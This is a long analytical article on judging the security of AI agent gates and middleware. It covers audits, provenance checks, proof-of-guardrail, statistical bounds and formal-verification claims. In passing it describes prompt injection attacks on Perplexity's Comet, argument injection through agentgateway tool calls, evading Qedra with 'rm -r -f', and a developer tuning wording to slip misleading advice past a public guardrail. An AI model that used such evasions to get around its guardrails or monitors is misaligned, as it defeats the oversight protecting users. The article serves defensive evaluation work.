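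The same tools also benefit new code. If runs cost about what they did for OpenBSD, a developer could have a model examine each file of a fifty-file gate once for about $1,000, or twenty times for about $20,000. That could give a new project more scrutiny in weeks than most old programs ever received from people.

Attackers can use models to scrutinize software in the same way. Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. If the quiet months after release existed because attackers needed time to learn a program, those months will probably get shorter as attackers use models to learn it faster.

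The impressive results also come mainly from one kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Agent gates more often fail by making a wrong decision, as in OpenClaw, where a device without the right to approve commands could approve one through the chat. Like a fuzzer, the model can catch such a mistake only if it has a correct description of what the gate should refuse. The false reports about curl came from misunderstanding what the software was meant to do. A small project will get more from an AI search if it first writes down what its gate must prevent, but it will still need someone to judge the reports.

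A clean result also goes out of date quickly as models improve. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Only a month earlier, they had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In this test it never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so in ten cases. A developer who reports that an AI search found nothing should therefore name the model, the date, the version of the code and the number of runs. Even large projects may not have all of this information. Curl, for example, has since joined OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for regularly scanning important open-source software. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that, as far as he knows, Anthropic doesn't say exactly which model it uses or how often it scans.

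## What does an independent audit add?

The report from an independent audit should show who searched for flaws, which version they examined and how long they took. A search is hard to judge without these details.

### From scope to retest

Symbolic Software's *Cryptography audits, from design to code* explains how Kobeissi's firm runs its audits. The client and the auditors agree on the scope, schedule and fee in writing before any work begins. For the /workspace gate, an audit might go like this:

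1. The client and the auditors pick one version of the source code and list the parts to examine. They might include the code that compares paths but leave out the tool that writes the file.
2. They agree on a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. An attacker who can create links inside /workspace is more dangerous than one who can only choose a path.
3. The auditors read the source, run the program and try to break it, for an agreed number of working days.
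4. They write up each flaw with the evidence, the conditions an attacker would need and a grade for severity.
5. The developers fix the flaws, and the auditors test the fixes. Symbolic Software does this only if the agreed scope includes it.
6. The client publishes the report, or decides not to.

The retest is worth paying for, since OpenClaw's first fix for its one-click flaw left a way around the sandbox. The length of the audit matters too. If two auditors spend two weeks on a program the size of Cedar's Rust code, each has to review almost 800 lines a day, even if they split the code between them.

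A good audit report also identifies the parts that work correctly. When Symbolic Software audited 4Mica, a payment network, it found the signatures and settlement calculations correct. The serious flaws were in how 4Mica handled failures. For example, one failed seizure of collateral could freeze every creditor in a settlement cycle. 4Mica has fixed all 24 findings.

Buyers sometimes confuse audits with other assessments, such as penetration tests. A penetration test is an attempt to break into a running system, often without the source code. It can show that an attack works in the real configuration, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the system is secure, which was Anderson's objection to tiger teams. Some reviews combine the two approaches. The security firm Trail of Bits used both threat modeling and adversarial testing to audit the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The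 firm found four prompt injection techniques that could extract a user's private Gmail data.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as how it restricts access to its systems. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period of months. A clean report might show that a second person reviews every change to a gate's code, but it would not show that the gate handles ".." correctly.

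The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The developer writes a "security target" that lists the product's security claims, a licensed laboratory checks them, and a national body certifies the result for one version in one configuration. The certificate often includes an assurance level from 1 to 7 for how thorough the evaluation was. A product can have a high level even if its security target claims very little, so a buyer has to read the security target as well.

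### Veria Labs and the LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects applications and agents to language models and tools, and controls which models and tools each user can access. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main repository for Python packages. They stayed up for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*. The company stopped releases for a week while it completed a forensic review with the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. It also hired Veria to audit the proxy, the server that handles the gateway's traffic.

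*Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) summarizes the results of Veria's audit. Dholakia and Jaffer are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, so this is the client's account. It does not give a threat model, the length of the audit or a list of the parts Veria examined. It describes Veria's finding and two from other researchers.

| Flaw | Severity | Found by | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
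| A forged login token could open another user's session | Critical | Veria Labs | The gateway compares whole tokens, using a hash |
| Any logged-in user could change the gateway's settings, which could lead to running code on the server | High | Lakera, a security firm | Only administrators can change them |
| The gateway revealed password hashes to logged-in users and accepted a hash in place of the password | High | A GitHub user and two researchers at iO Digital | Stronger hashes, which the gateway no longer reveals |

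Veria found a mistake that a careful reader can spot in the source code. LiteLLM can accept a type of login token called a JWT. It cached each user's details under the first 20 characters of the token. Those characters encode the first 15 bytes of the token's header, typically `{"alg":"RS256",`, which only names the signing algorithm. All users whose tokens started this way shared one cache entry, and an attacker could access it by forging a token with the same beginning. A test with a single user would pass. The flaw affected only deployments that had turned on JWT logins, which are off by default.

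Version 1.83.0 fixed all three flaws but still had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys. Someone later reported it through LiteLLM's new bug bounty, and LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. Veria may have missed the flaw, or it may not have reached that code yet because its audit was still going on. Users could tell which if LiteLLM had published the audit's scope.

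Veria had also checked the previous 20 versions for signs of tampering and found none. This narrower check did not show that those versions were secure, because at least the latest of them must have contained the flaws that 1.83.0 fixed.

### KelpDAO and the edge of the scope

An audit can also miss flaws between components, because each component may work correctly on its own. One such flaw in LiteLLM involved custom guardrails, which are checks that a deployer adds. If a guardrail returned the whole request in its answer, LiteLLM logged that answer, including any API keys in the request.

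OSV's *CVE-2026-29791* describes a related flaw in agentgateway, another open-source gateway. Before version 0.12.0, agentgateway did not clean up the values in a tool call when it converted the call into a web request. An argument meant as an order number could therefore contain characters that changed the request's address. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation treats this as one case of a general problem, a mismatch between the operation as represented in the gateway and what the service behind it receives.

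The costliest recent example comes from cryptocurrency and did not involve an AI agent. On April 18, 2026, attackers took 116,500 rsETH tokens, worth about $292 million, from a bridge belonging to KelpDAO. A bridge holds tokens on one blockchain and releases them when it receives confirmation that someone has locked the matching tokens on another. KelpDAO's bridge used LayerZero's messaging system, in which separate verifiers confirm each message.

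LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), to which the security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant contributed, reconstructs the attack:

1. On March 6, the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code, which let them steal the session keys that gave access to part of LayerZero's cloud.
2. By April 18, they had altered two servers that told LayerZero's verifier what was happening on the other blockchain. The servers could now give the verifier false answers while giving LayerZero's monitoring tools correct ones.
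3. At 16:30 UTC, they began flooding the outside servers that the verifier also used, so it had to rely on the two altered ones.
4. At 17:35, the bridge released the tokens in response to a forged message that the verifier had signed.

KelpDAO had configured the bridge to require a signature from just one verifier, and the bridge received that signature. The attackers did not steal the signing keys or exploit a bug in the contracts, which are the programs on the blockchain.

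KelpDAO had paid for an audit of its contracts, but the number of verifiers was a setting outside the scope, according to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). OpenZeppelin, which audits contracts, also says such audits typically don't examine how a client has configured other companies' services, or what happens if servers outside the blockchain fail. Both firms sell services meant to fill this gap. Auditors can find this kind of weakness if the client includes it in the scope. Symbolic Software's audit of 4Mica, for example, warned about operator and administrator keys held by single accounts, a similar dependence on one party. OpenZeppelin's claim that no audit would have caught KelpDAO's problem is therefore too strong.

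Even then, the date of the audit might have mattered. LayerZero says that KelpDAO's bridge once required two verifiers and that KelpDAO later cut this to one. If so, auditors who checked the setting before the change would have had no reason to object. OpenZeppelin instead describes the setting as a common default that nobody had revisited since deployment. LayerZero also has a reason to stress the setting, because the attackers altered LayerZero's own servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Blamed for $290m KelpDAO Crypto Heist* reports that each company blamed the other. KelpDAO says LayerZero had approved the configuration, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*.

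A certificate about LayerZero's procedures might not have helped either. The company required multi-factor authentication for its cloud consoles, and an assessor who looked for that control would have found it. The attackers got around it by using sessions the developer had already logged in to. The two altered servers ran in different regions, but both could be reached through the same developer's access, so neither was much of a backup for the other.

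Deployers of agent middleware should ask for an audit that covers the data sources a gate relies on and the people who can change them. For example, if a gate allows refunds only for orders marked as paid, someone who can change the order database can get a refund approved without touching the gate.

### Who pays, and how often auditors return

The client usually pays for an audit, and this can affect the result even if everyone is honest. A client may leave out code that it considers unimportant, pay for too few days of work or keep an embarrassing report private. Auditors who hope for more work from the same client have a reason to be lenient.

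A contract can protect the auditors' independence. When Symbolic Software reviewed the protocol of the messaging app Telegram, it retained full editorial control and reproduced the terms in its report. A company called Global Network Solutions, not Telegram, commissioned the review in 2025, and the report became public in 2026 through a Swiss court filing. A client that did not make the software may prefer a critical report, so readers should find out who paid and why.

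Clients sometimes have a good reason to delay publication. LiteLLM plans to send fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities to organizations through a private registry before it releases them publicly. It argues that attackers can use AI agents to turn a public patch into an attack before users have upgraded. Until the public release, people who use the public version won't know about the flaw, and outside researchers can't check the fix.

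Few rules require repeated testing by outsiders, and the best-established ones were not written for agents. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes, but a sufficiently independent internal team may carry them out. DORA, the European Union's law on digital resilience in finance, requires selected firms to undergo tests modeled on real attackers at least every three years. These tests cover an agent's gate only if the gate is in scope.

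AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, is more demanding. The version published in 2025 called for outside testing every three months, including tests of an agent's tool calls. For middleware, the card industry's rule about retesting after significant changes may matter more than the interval, because a new tool or a changed setting can make an audit out of date within a day.

### Is the audited version the one that is running?

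An audit report should identify the reviewed code by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. Users who build the software themselves can check that their source has the same hash. Most people download a finished package, so they need a way to confirm that it was built from the audited source.

A digital signature shows that someone with the developer's signing key approved the package. A provenance record is a signed statement from the build system about which source code and build steps produced the package, so users can compare that source with the version in the audit report. SLSA is a common framework for these records, and Sigstore provides tools for signing and checking software.

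These checks are weaker if an attacker takes over the build system. On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline, which the company had rebuilt after the March attack, "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 that stole credentials. Users who relied on the signature alone would have had no warning. If the build is reproducible, outsiders can compile the same source and check that the files match, which would expose malware added during the build. Users can also stay on the audited version, but then they miss later fixes. For example, anyone who stayed on LiteLLM 1.83.0 would still have had the SQL injection flaw.

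None of this helps people who chat with an agent on somebody else's server, because they never receive the software. A developer could advertise a guardrail and not run it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to check whether the guardrail is running. The method uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.

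The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a small program, f, that controls everything going into and out of the agent. The isolated environment computes a hash of f, called m, when it loads the program. Only then does the developer load the agent, so m does not depend on the agent and the developer can keep its instructions secret. If a user sends a message x and receives a reply r, the program computes:

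d = Hash(x, r)

The environment then signs a document that contains m and d. The user checks three things:

- The signature comes from the company that runs the environment, such as Amazon.
- m matches the hash that the user computes from the published code of f.
- d matches the user's own message and the reply.

If an auditor had reviewed f and published its hash, the user could also confirm that the agent's server runs the audited version.

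Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the user's checks caught every change. This result follows from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that they implemented it correctly. Replies and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each signed document added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01.

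The user still has to trust Amazon to compute the hash correctly and protect its keys. In one experiment, the guardrail also called Llama Guard 3, a safety model running on an outside service. The document proves which code made the call, but the user has to trust the service to run the right model.

Jin and colleagues say that developers should not advertise the result as proof of safety, because a guardrail can run exactly as published and still make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also privately test ways to get past it. The developer of a financial news agent, for example, could find wording that gets misleading advice through, and users would receive that advice with a valid proof. The design also fails if the agent can run its own commands inside the isolated environment, since it could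 then bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that after the environment has computed the hash, developers load only text instructions, not executable code.

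## Why is a young project with few users hard to assess?

Most new middleware has no audit report or published vulnerabilities, and often hardly anyone has tried it. For example, syva is a small Rust program that controls what software in a cluster of containers may open, run or shut down. Its developers created the project on April 4, 2026. Eight days later, its entry in an open-source project directory, Ecosyste.ms' *syva* (2026), showed one star and no forks, watchers or open issues. The lack of issues could mean that syva has no flaws, or that nobody has looked for any.

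### What silence is worth

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new gate contains a serious flaw. Each competent examiner who looks has a 2% chance of finding it, independently of the others. If the flaw exists, n examiners all miss it with probability 0.98^n. If it doesn't exist, they find nothing for certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flaw is there after n examiners have found nothing is:

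0.98^n / (1 + 0.98^n)

After 5 examiners, 0.98^5 is 0.90 and the chance is still 47%. After 200, 0.98^200 is 0.018 and the chance is 1.7%.

Examiners are rarely independent, though. Suppose one serious flaw in four is a kind that no examiner would notice, perhaps because they all use the same AI model or all read the parser and skip the configuration. If each examiner has an independent 2% chance of noticing any other serious flaw, the chance that n examiners all miss an existing one is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.98^n, which never falls below 0.25.

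| Examiners who found nothing | Chance of a flaw if they are independent | Chance if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 47% | 48% |
| 50 | 27% | 34% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 20% |

Hiring another 800 examiners of the same kind barely helps. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a similar problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Separate teams write programs for the same task, in the hope that one version will be right where another fails. In experiments, the versions failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, a flaw that fifty people have missed is probably harder than average to find, so the next person's chance of finding it is below 2%.

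A different method can find flaws that repeating the same one would miss. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in the Monad blockchain that Claude Opus 4.8 overlooked and formal verification exposed. The company is reporting on its own code, but its account is consistent with the arithmetic.

The owner of a young gate usually doesn't know how many people have looked for flaws (n) either. If n is equally likely to be 5 or 200, the chance that the gate has a flaw when nobody has reported one is 32%. That is much closer to the chance for 5 people than for 200, because an absence of reports is more likely when few people have looked.

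### The rule of three

Ordinary use also produces evidence, since every call that a gate handles correctly is a successful trial. If the gate fails on a share p of calls, it gets through n independent calls without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

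Octavian Untila's substrate-guard, introduced in *Emergent Formal Verification* (2026), checks the actions and output of AI agents with fixed rules and the solver Z3. In another paper, Untila reports no violations in 2,788 events from a system of 125 agents. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the violation rate near 0.11%. This bound applies only to what substrate-guard counts as a violation. It doesn't show how often substrate-guard misses one, because a monitor that never flagged anything would also report no violations.

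Qedra is a gate for coding agents that blocks actions such as deleting a repository. Its developer, who uses the name ss1738, tested it on 3,790 commands from the build scripts of 49 popular projects and reports in *agent-guardrail* that it wrongly blocked none of them. That result puts the upper bound on its rate of wrongful blocks near 0.08%.

But ss1738 reached zero only after fixing a rule that had made Qedra block four harmless commands in this sample, including one that deleted a single build folder. The rule of three applies only to commands that played no part in the fix. Four failures in 3,790 give an upper bound of about 0.24% on the earlier version's rate of wrongly blocked commands. The corrected version is probably better, but ss1738 would need a fresh sample to show by how much.

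The commands also came from up to three files per project, and commands in the same file tend to be similar. For a team that wants to know whether Qedra will interfere with its own project, the sample is better treated as 49 trials, which puts the bound at about 6%.

ss1738 says openly that the sample contains no malicious commands. Qedra allows anything its rules do not recognize, so a version with no rules at all would also have had no false blocks.

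### Why the bounds don't hold for attackers

Like the Good-Turing estimate for fuzzing, the rule of three fails against an attacker, who chooses the calls that go wrong. Qedra recognizes `rm -rf`, the usual command for deleting a folder and everything in it, but ss1738 acknowledges that `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing, can evade detection. If build scripts seldom use the second form, it hardly affects the measured error rate, but an attacker who knows about it can use it every time.

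Attacks that the developer chooses have the same weakness. In Qedra's demonstration, the gate blocked all six destructive actions, but ss1738 wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the six were not a random sample of attacks. Even if they had been, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the gate misses no more than 39% of attacks.

### How many hours without a failure?

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much failure-free operation a strong claim needs. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so a program survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about λ and has watched the program for t₀ hours without a failure. High rates are now less plausible, since they would probably have caused a failure already, and the observer gives each rate the weight t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over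 those weights gives:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. So a gate that has run for a month without failing has an even chance of lasting another month and a 1 in 13 chance of lasting another year.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as civil aircraft, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer without prior beliefs would have to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to give even odds that the next billion would also be failure-free. More modest claims also require long observation. A book chapter on the website of RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, discusses an industrial safety standard whose guidance calls for nearly 500,000 failure-free hours to have 99% confidence in 100,000 hours without failure. Some in the field consider even that guidance "not very useful".

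A gate with 1,000 installations accumulates 1,000 months of operation in one month, which would take a single installation 83 years. That time counts as evidence only if somebody would notice a failure. Owners notice when a gate blocks their work, but a malicious call that it wrongly allows may look like any other entry in the log.

A developer's reputation doesn't make up for the lack of evidence about a new project. If all n of a team's earlier products were sound, and we had no opinion of the team beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one is sound at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three sound products, that chance is 80%. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

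### What the proofs cover

Because young projects have little history, some of their developers offer proofs instead. ss1738 says that only Qedra's rules for git are proved. The Z3 solver searches for an action that the gate would allow and that would rewrite the history of a protected branch, such as a forced push, and finds none. When ss1738 deletes the rule about rebasing, another way to rewrite history, Z3 immediately returns a rebase of the main branch as a counterexample.

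The proof applies to structured git calls. It doesn't cover the Python code that runs the rules or the parser that reads shell commands, so an agent that types git commands into a shell also depends on unproved code. All the other protections are text patterns. In the Claude Code version, the gate lets a call through if the gate itself has an error, because ss1738 thinks people would uninstall a gate that stopped their agent.

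On Manifund, a site that raises money for projects, ss1738 asked for $40,000 to fund six months of work. About $6,000 of that would pay for an independent review of the git policy and of the cryptography in Qedra's signed records. ss1738 also said the results came from replayed commands, not live deployments, and named adoption as the real risk.

substrate-guard uses Z3 in several ways, and some of them prove very little. To check a shell command, it first compares the text with ten categories of dangerous patterns and marks each as true or false. Z3 then confirms whether all ten are false, which an ordinary line of code could do. Any mistake in the patterns goes straight into the "verified" result. A more useful finding is that no tool with a free-text argument can pass the check, because the solver can always construct a text that contains something forbidden. Untila recommends lists of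 permitted values instead. His 135 test cases all gave the right answer, which would put the upper bound at 2.2% if they were a random sample.

#### Clawdstrike

Backbay Labs' *Clawdstrike*, the project's front page, advertises "Formally verified" near the top but also calls the software beta and "not yet production-hardened for large-scale deployments". ClawdStrike's *Formal Verification* explains that the proofs mainly concern how the engine combines the verdicts of its separate checks, called guards. The engine denies an action if any guard denies it, and a disabled guard has no effect.

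The developers say they have not proved that the patterns catch every threat, that the model-based guards detect attacks, or that the program reads policy files correctly. One proved property is that the engine allows an action if no guard applies to it. The slogan "Fail closed" on the front page might lead readers to expect the opposite.

Users can also have their own policies checked for "completeness", which requires at least one rule for each type of action. A rule about a single file therefore seems to count as covering file access. The automatic check that the proofs still match the Rust code runs weekly and doesn't block changes, so a new version could be out for days before anyone learns that a proof no longer applies.

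#### Nucleus

Nucleus is an agent runtime whose developers describe its permission system as formally verified. In March 2026, the project's front page (coproduct-opensource, *Nucleus*) listed 297 conditions that Z3 had checked and 32 proofs by bounded model checking. The developers wrote that automatic checks prevented either count from falling.

One of the proved claims concerned an operator that tightens an agent's permissions when they combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The March page listed this operator as monotone, meaning that if an agent starts with fewer permissions than another, it also ends up with fewer. By June, coproduct-opensource's *Nucleus Documentation* included a proof that it is not monotone. Suppose agent A can read private files and push code, and agent B can do both and also browse the web. Only B has the dangerous combination, so the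 operator makes B ask before pushing but lets A push freely, even though A started with fewer permissions.

This behavior is sensible, and the developers present the counterexample as a success for their proofs. But either the operator's definition changed or the earlier proof was about something else. Meanwhile, the developers had dropped the tool behind the 297 conditions and restarted their count with 113 model-checking proofs and about 277 Lean theorems. Someone following only the totals would have seen a rise from 329 to about 390.

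| Project | Outside review | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Qedra | ss1738 is seeking money for one | Replayed commands and demonstrations |
| substrate-guard | The paper that introduces it names none | Untila's 125-agent system |
| Clawdstrike | The verification guide names none | Beta, with a warning about large deployments |
| Nucleus | The list of proved claims names none | Works in GitHub's automated builds; the version with full isolation had no production deployment in March |

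### Stars, downloads and test counts

Star and download counts are poor substitutes for reviews or a long record of use. A star takes one click and doesn't show that anyone read the code. Download counts include automated builds, which may fetch the same package many times a day for one team. If all 119 people who starred a project were competent, independent examiners and none reported a flaw, the chance of a flaw in the earlier example would fall from 50% to 8%. If only five of them had read the code, it would fall only to 47%.

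Blackwall, a network firewall with a decoy server run by a language model, had 119 stars four days after its release. Its maintainer had published about 8,500 lines of largely AI-written code at once, with 123 tests. *When AI Writes Your Firewall, Check the Math*, a code review on wshoffner.dev, found that two parts of the code scored suspicious visitors on different scales, one running from 0 to 1 and the other adding 15 points at a time. After a single alert, a visitor's score needed about 750 steps to fall back to the trusted range. The decoy server also removed only the first block of the model's private reasoning from each reply, so an attacker could have read a second one.

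The reviewer thought the code that runs inside the Linux kernel was good. Linux loads such code only if it passes a safety check, but nothing had forced the maintainer to test how the parts worked together. The maintainer, who had found the scoring error independently, released a rewritten version within hours of the reviewer proposing a fix. The project kept its stars even though the new code had no track record.

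AI has also made proofs easy to produce. In *Lean Squad* (2026), GitHub researcher Don Syme describes an automated workflow that wrote more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three programs with almost no human work. The theorems were useful, since the workflow also found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But the number of theorems is a poor measure of how much anyone thought about security. A proof that the order of combining two permissions doesn't matter adds as much to the count as a proof that no secret leaves the system.

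Developers also use the word "verified" loosely. The documentation for Nucleus's permission library, Docs.rs' *portcullis 1.0.0*, describes the laws for combining permissions as "verified by property-based tests", meaning that a program tested them on random examples. Nucleus's front page lists 256 random cases per property.

### The case for newcomers

Developers of new tools can reply that a proof doesn't need users. Anyone can rerun it on the first day and get the same result as ten years later, whether a famous laboratory or an unknown programmer's AI model wrote it. People still have to check that the specification means what they want, as Varun Pant of AWS stresses in a talk, *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (2026). The proof also has to stay public. Outsiders could no longer rerun OpenClaw's models after OpenClaw's link to them stopped working.

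A proof also supports a different kind of claim from a record of use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini write that good practice and proofs are evidence of the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no relevant flaw. If that chance is 90%, the program has at least a 90% chance of running for any length of time without failing. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposes to test a theory of certification in which confidence that software has no faults supports a cautious prediction that it will run without failing.

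This helps a great deal against attackers, because they can defeat a gate that fails on even one call in a million, but not one that has no flaws. But it's hard to know whether 90% is the right figure. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Many flaws in verified software are also outside the part that was verified.

Newcomers can also point out that people can read a small program, such as a small gate, from beginning to end. This is less true of Nucleus, whose developers describe a verified core of 10,000 to 15,000 lines and about 70,000 lines of other code. At 500 lines a day, a reviewer would need four to six weeks for the core and another seven months for the rest.

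The best argument for adopting a young tool is that no tool can gain a record if everyone refuses new ones. Often the alternative is an agent with no security middleware, and middleware that stops only clumsy attacks is still better than none. But it is better only if the owner doesn't give the agent more access because of it, and if the middleware itself adds no serious risk. Middleware that stores passwords or forwards all traffic can make security worse, as the malicious versions of LiteLLM did.

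### Getting evidence without a crowd

The easiest step for developers is to publish the gate's limits. Coproduct-opensource's *Verified Claims*, which covers Nucleus, follows each claim with a paragraph headed "What it does NOT prove". Nucleus's developers also disclose 146 places where the program opens files, starts other programs or uses the network without going through the verified layer. Those operations still get a permission check, but a bug in the surrounding code could cause an action without one. This is a serious gap in a product meant to control every action, and outsiders might have needed weeks to find it. Another young gate, *authgate kernel*, has one public file on what its developers have verified and another that lists the gaps. Examiners can start from these lists, though they can't include flaws the developers don't know about.

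A developer can also pay people to attack the gate. In the earlier example, 146 examiners with a 2% chance each of finding a flaw would have to find nothing to bring the chance that one exists down from 50% to 5%. If each has a 20% chance, 14 are enough, so a small project should spend its money on a few skilled people with plenty of time. An unclaimed reward is no better evidence than a lack of bug reports unless the developer knows who tried and for how long, so it makes sense to pay for time and written notes as well as for flaws. The developer can estimate the examiners' skill by planting a flaw in a copy of the gate. If 3 of 15 find it, their chance of finding a similar flaw is about 20%, although a real one may be harder to see.

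Staged deployment limits the damage while evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could face less strict requirements early in their working life, if people openly accept the risk. The owner of an email agent could begin with a test mailbox and a gate that only records its decisions. Next, the gate could guard an agent that reads real mail but can't send any. The agent could later be allowed to write to colleagues, and finally to outsiders. If the gate handles 3,000 ordinary calls without a wrong refusal, the owner can use the rule of three to estimate that it wrongly refuses fewer than about 0.1% of such calls. The owner still needs attackers to test the gate to find out what it wrongly allows.

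Bishop argues that developers of safety-critical software can make stronger claims if they account for correcting faults after failures reveal them, and for anything outside the software that may prevent a failure from becoming an accident. In the simplest case, where every correction works, a program with five faults can fail at most five times. If a second safeguard stops nine in ten failures from doing harm, the expected number of accidents over the program's life is at most 0.5. When attackers are involved, the first failure can affect many installations before anyone corrects the fault, which is another reason to start with few installations.

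The second safeguard should work differently from the first. If two gates each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% of attacks get past both. That rises to 5% if half of the attacks that get past the first gate also get past the second, and it would probably be higher still for two gates that look for the same text patterns. ss1738 recommends running Qedra in front of a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the machine however the agent writes the command. A sandbox can't distinguish an important git branch from any other, but the git server can reject a forced push to that branch even if Qedra and the sandbox both let the command through.
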